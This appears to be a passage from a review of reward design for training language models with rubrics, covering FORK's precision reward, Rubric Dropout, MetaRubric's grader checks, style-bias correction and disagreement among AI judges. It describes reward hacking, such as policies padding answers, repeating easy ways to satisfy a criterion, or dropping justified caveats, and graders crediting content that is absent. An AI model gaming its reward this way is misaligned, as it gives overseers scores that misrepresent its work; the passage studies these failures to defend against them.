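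Even a well-grouped rubric mostly lists what an answer should contain. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a cost for everything else. Their reward, called FORK, combines coverage *R*, the weighted share of the rubric an answer meets, with precision *P*, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. With equal weight on the two,

$$\text{reward} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

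Suppose an answer has ten sentences, six of them necessary and correct, and meets 60% of the rubric. Its coverage and precision are both 0.6, so its combined reward is also 0.6. If it adds twenty sentences, three of them useful, and coverage rises to 80%, a reward for coverage alone would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. But precision falls to nine sentences in thirty, so the combined reward falls to 0.44.

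A grader decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share equally, so four sentences that make the same point get a quarter each. The grader then sets a threshold and counts sentences with less credit as unnecessary.

Ryu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same small model Mahmoud and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's medical answers to the starting model's only 10.6% of the time after ordinary coverage training, but 68.0% of the time after training with FORK. On HealthBench, the figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. Coverage stayed similar, and answers were up to 2.6 times shorter. FORK also had higher precision than a version of the rubric that gave more weight to avoiding faults.

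These are the largest improvements from any change to the rubric, but they depend on the rubric being complete. A sentence that no criterion requires counts as unnecessary even if a reader would want it. If the rice rubric mentioned only the American limit, including the British limit in the two-country answer would lower its reward, and the policy would learn to leave out a justified doubt. A coverage reward would have ignored the British limit. The correctness score also depends on the grader's own opinion, whereas Chen and colleagues' factuality reward was based on looking claims up on the web.

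### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a fixed rubric by repeating an easy way to satisfy one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary because many rubrics reward good organisation. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this less reliable by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. This requires no extra grading.

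Some rubrics include the same requirement twice. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time, so a variant removes similar criteria together.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, to check progress every 20 steps on questions from other datasets. Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science rubrics peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, they peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. Averaged over the last 200 steps, dropout raised scores by 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine.

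So dropout slows the decline without stopping it. Averaged over many steps, each criterion still rewards the same behaviour in the same proportion, and a tidy summary still earns reward whenever its criterion isn't dropped. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better science model than continuing to step 600 with dropout. But a developer has to pay for the better grader to know when to stop, and Yang and colleagues designed dropout for training runs where that grader is too expensive to supply the reward.

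### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

All of these rubric methods assume that the grader can tell whether an answer meets a criterion. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested that assumption on 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that satisfied the criterion and left the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

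In one example, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to go for check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. One rubric criterion is asking where the patient lives. The answer states only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. This kind of mistake is more serious under all-or-nothing scoring, where wrongly marking one criterion as met can earn the answer the points for a whole group of criteria.

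In MetaRubric, the grader gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The answer's credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three. A small separate model also tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, which works only if that answer contains the relevant facts. During training, the system rewords vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy keeps failing.

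MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary rubric training, depending on the model. The gain on HealthBench-Hard was about 3 points. The PubMedQA result is unusually good evidence because known answers leave less room for a grader's taste to affect the score. But MetaRubric changes so many things at once that it's hard to say which of them helped.

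### Somebody has to name the style

People often object that correcting a reward model requires the developer to decide in advance which features are style. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five, Shinoda and colleagues chose five, and BiasReducer uses seven. On JudgeBiasBench, BiasReducer's selections from its list included the most useful available correction in 30 of 35 cases, compared with about 20 expected from random selection. However, it can't correct a bias that isn't on the list. None of the three lists includes explanation, so all three methods would miss a true but irrelevant reason that makes a wrong answer look more reliable.

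The automatic method that Movva and colleagues used to find recurring differences between answers could identify features that might need correcting, but not which ones do. For example, structure and jargon were both on Bharadwaj and colleagues' list, but only jargon needed correcting. It is sensible to measure human preferences on rewritten pairs first, then correct only the features on which the model and people differ.

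With rubrics, whoever writes the criteria and failure clauses, usually another language model, decides which style features to reward. That decision is at least specific to the prompt, so a rubric can reward numbered steps in a recipe without rewarding them everywhere.

### Grading a correction with another AI judge

The other serious objection is that most of the grading in these studies was done by AI judges, which also favor certain styles. Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to label training pairs for a Llama model, then had GPT-4 Turbo judge the model's answers against its own. When they added the character penalty to the smaller reward model, the trained Llama's win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Whether the penalty helped therefore depends on whether the judge was right to prefer longer answers. CIRM raised the win rate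 to 50.1% and the length-adjusted rate to 41.9%, which makes its benefit easier to accept despite its small effect on RM-Bench.

A judge told to disregard style may still reward it. Claude Sonnet 5 graded BiasReducer's policies under instructions not to reward length, formatting or confidence. Those instructions make it a fairer judge of content if it can follow them, but the researchers didn't compare its grades with people's.

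Two judges can also disagree almost completely. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared answers from before and after additive rubric training, without seeing any rubric. On medical questions, both preferred the untrained model's answers, DeepSeek in 66% of pairs and GPT in 94%. On science questions, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answers in only 1% of pairs, while GPT preferred them in 90%. A researcher using only one of these judges would have concluded that rubric training made scientific answers either much better or much worse, depending on the judge.
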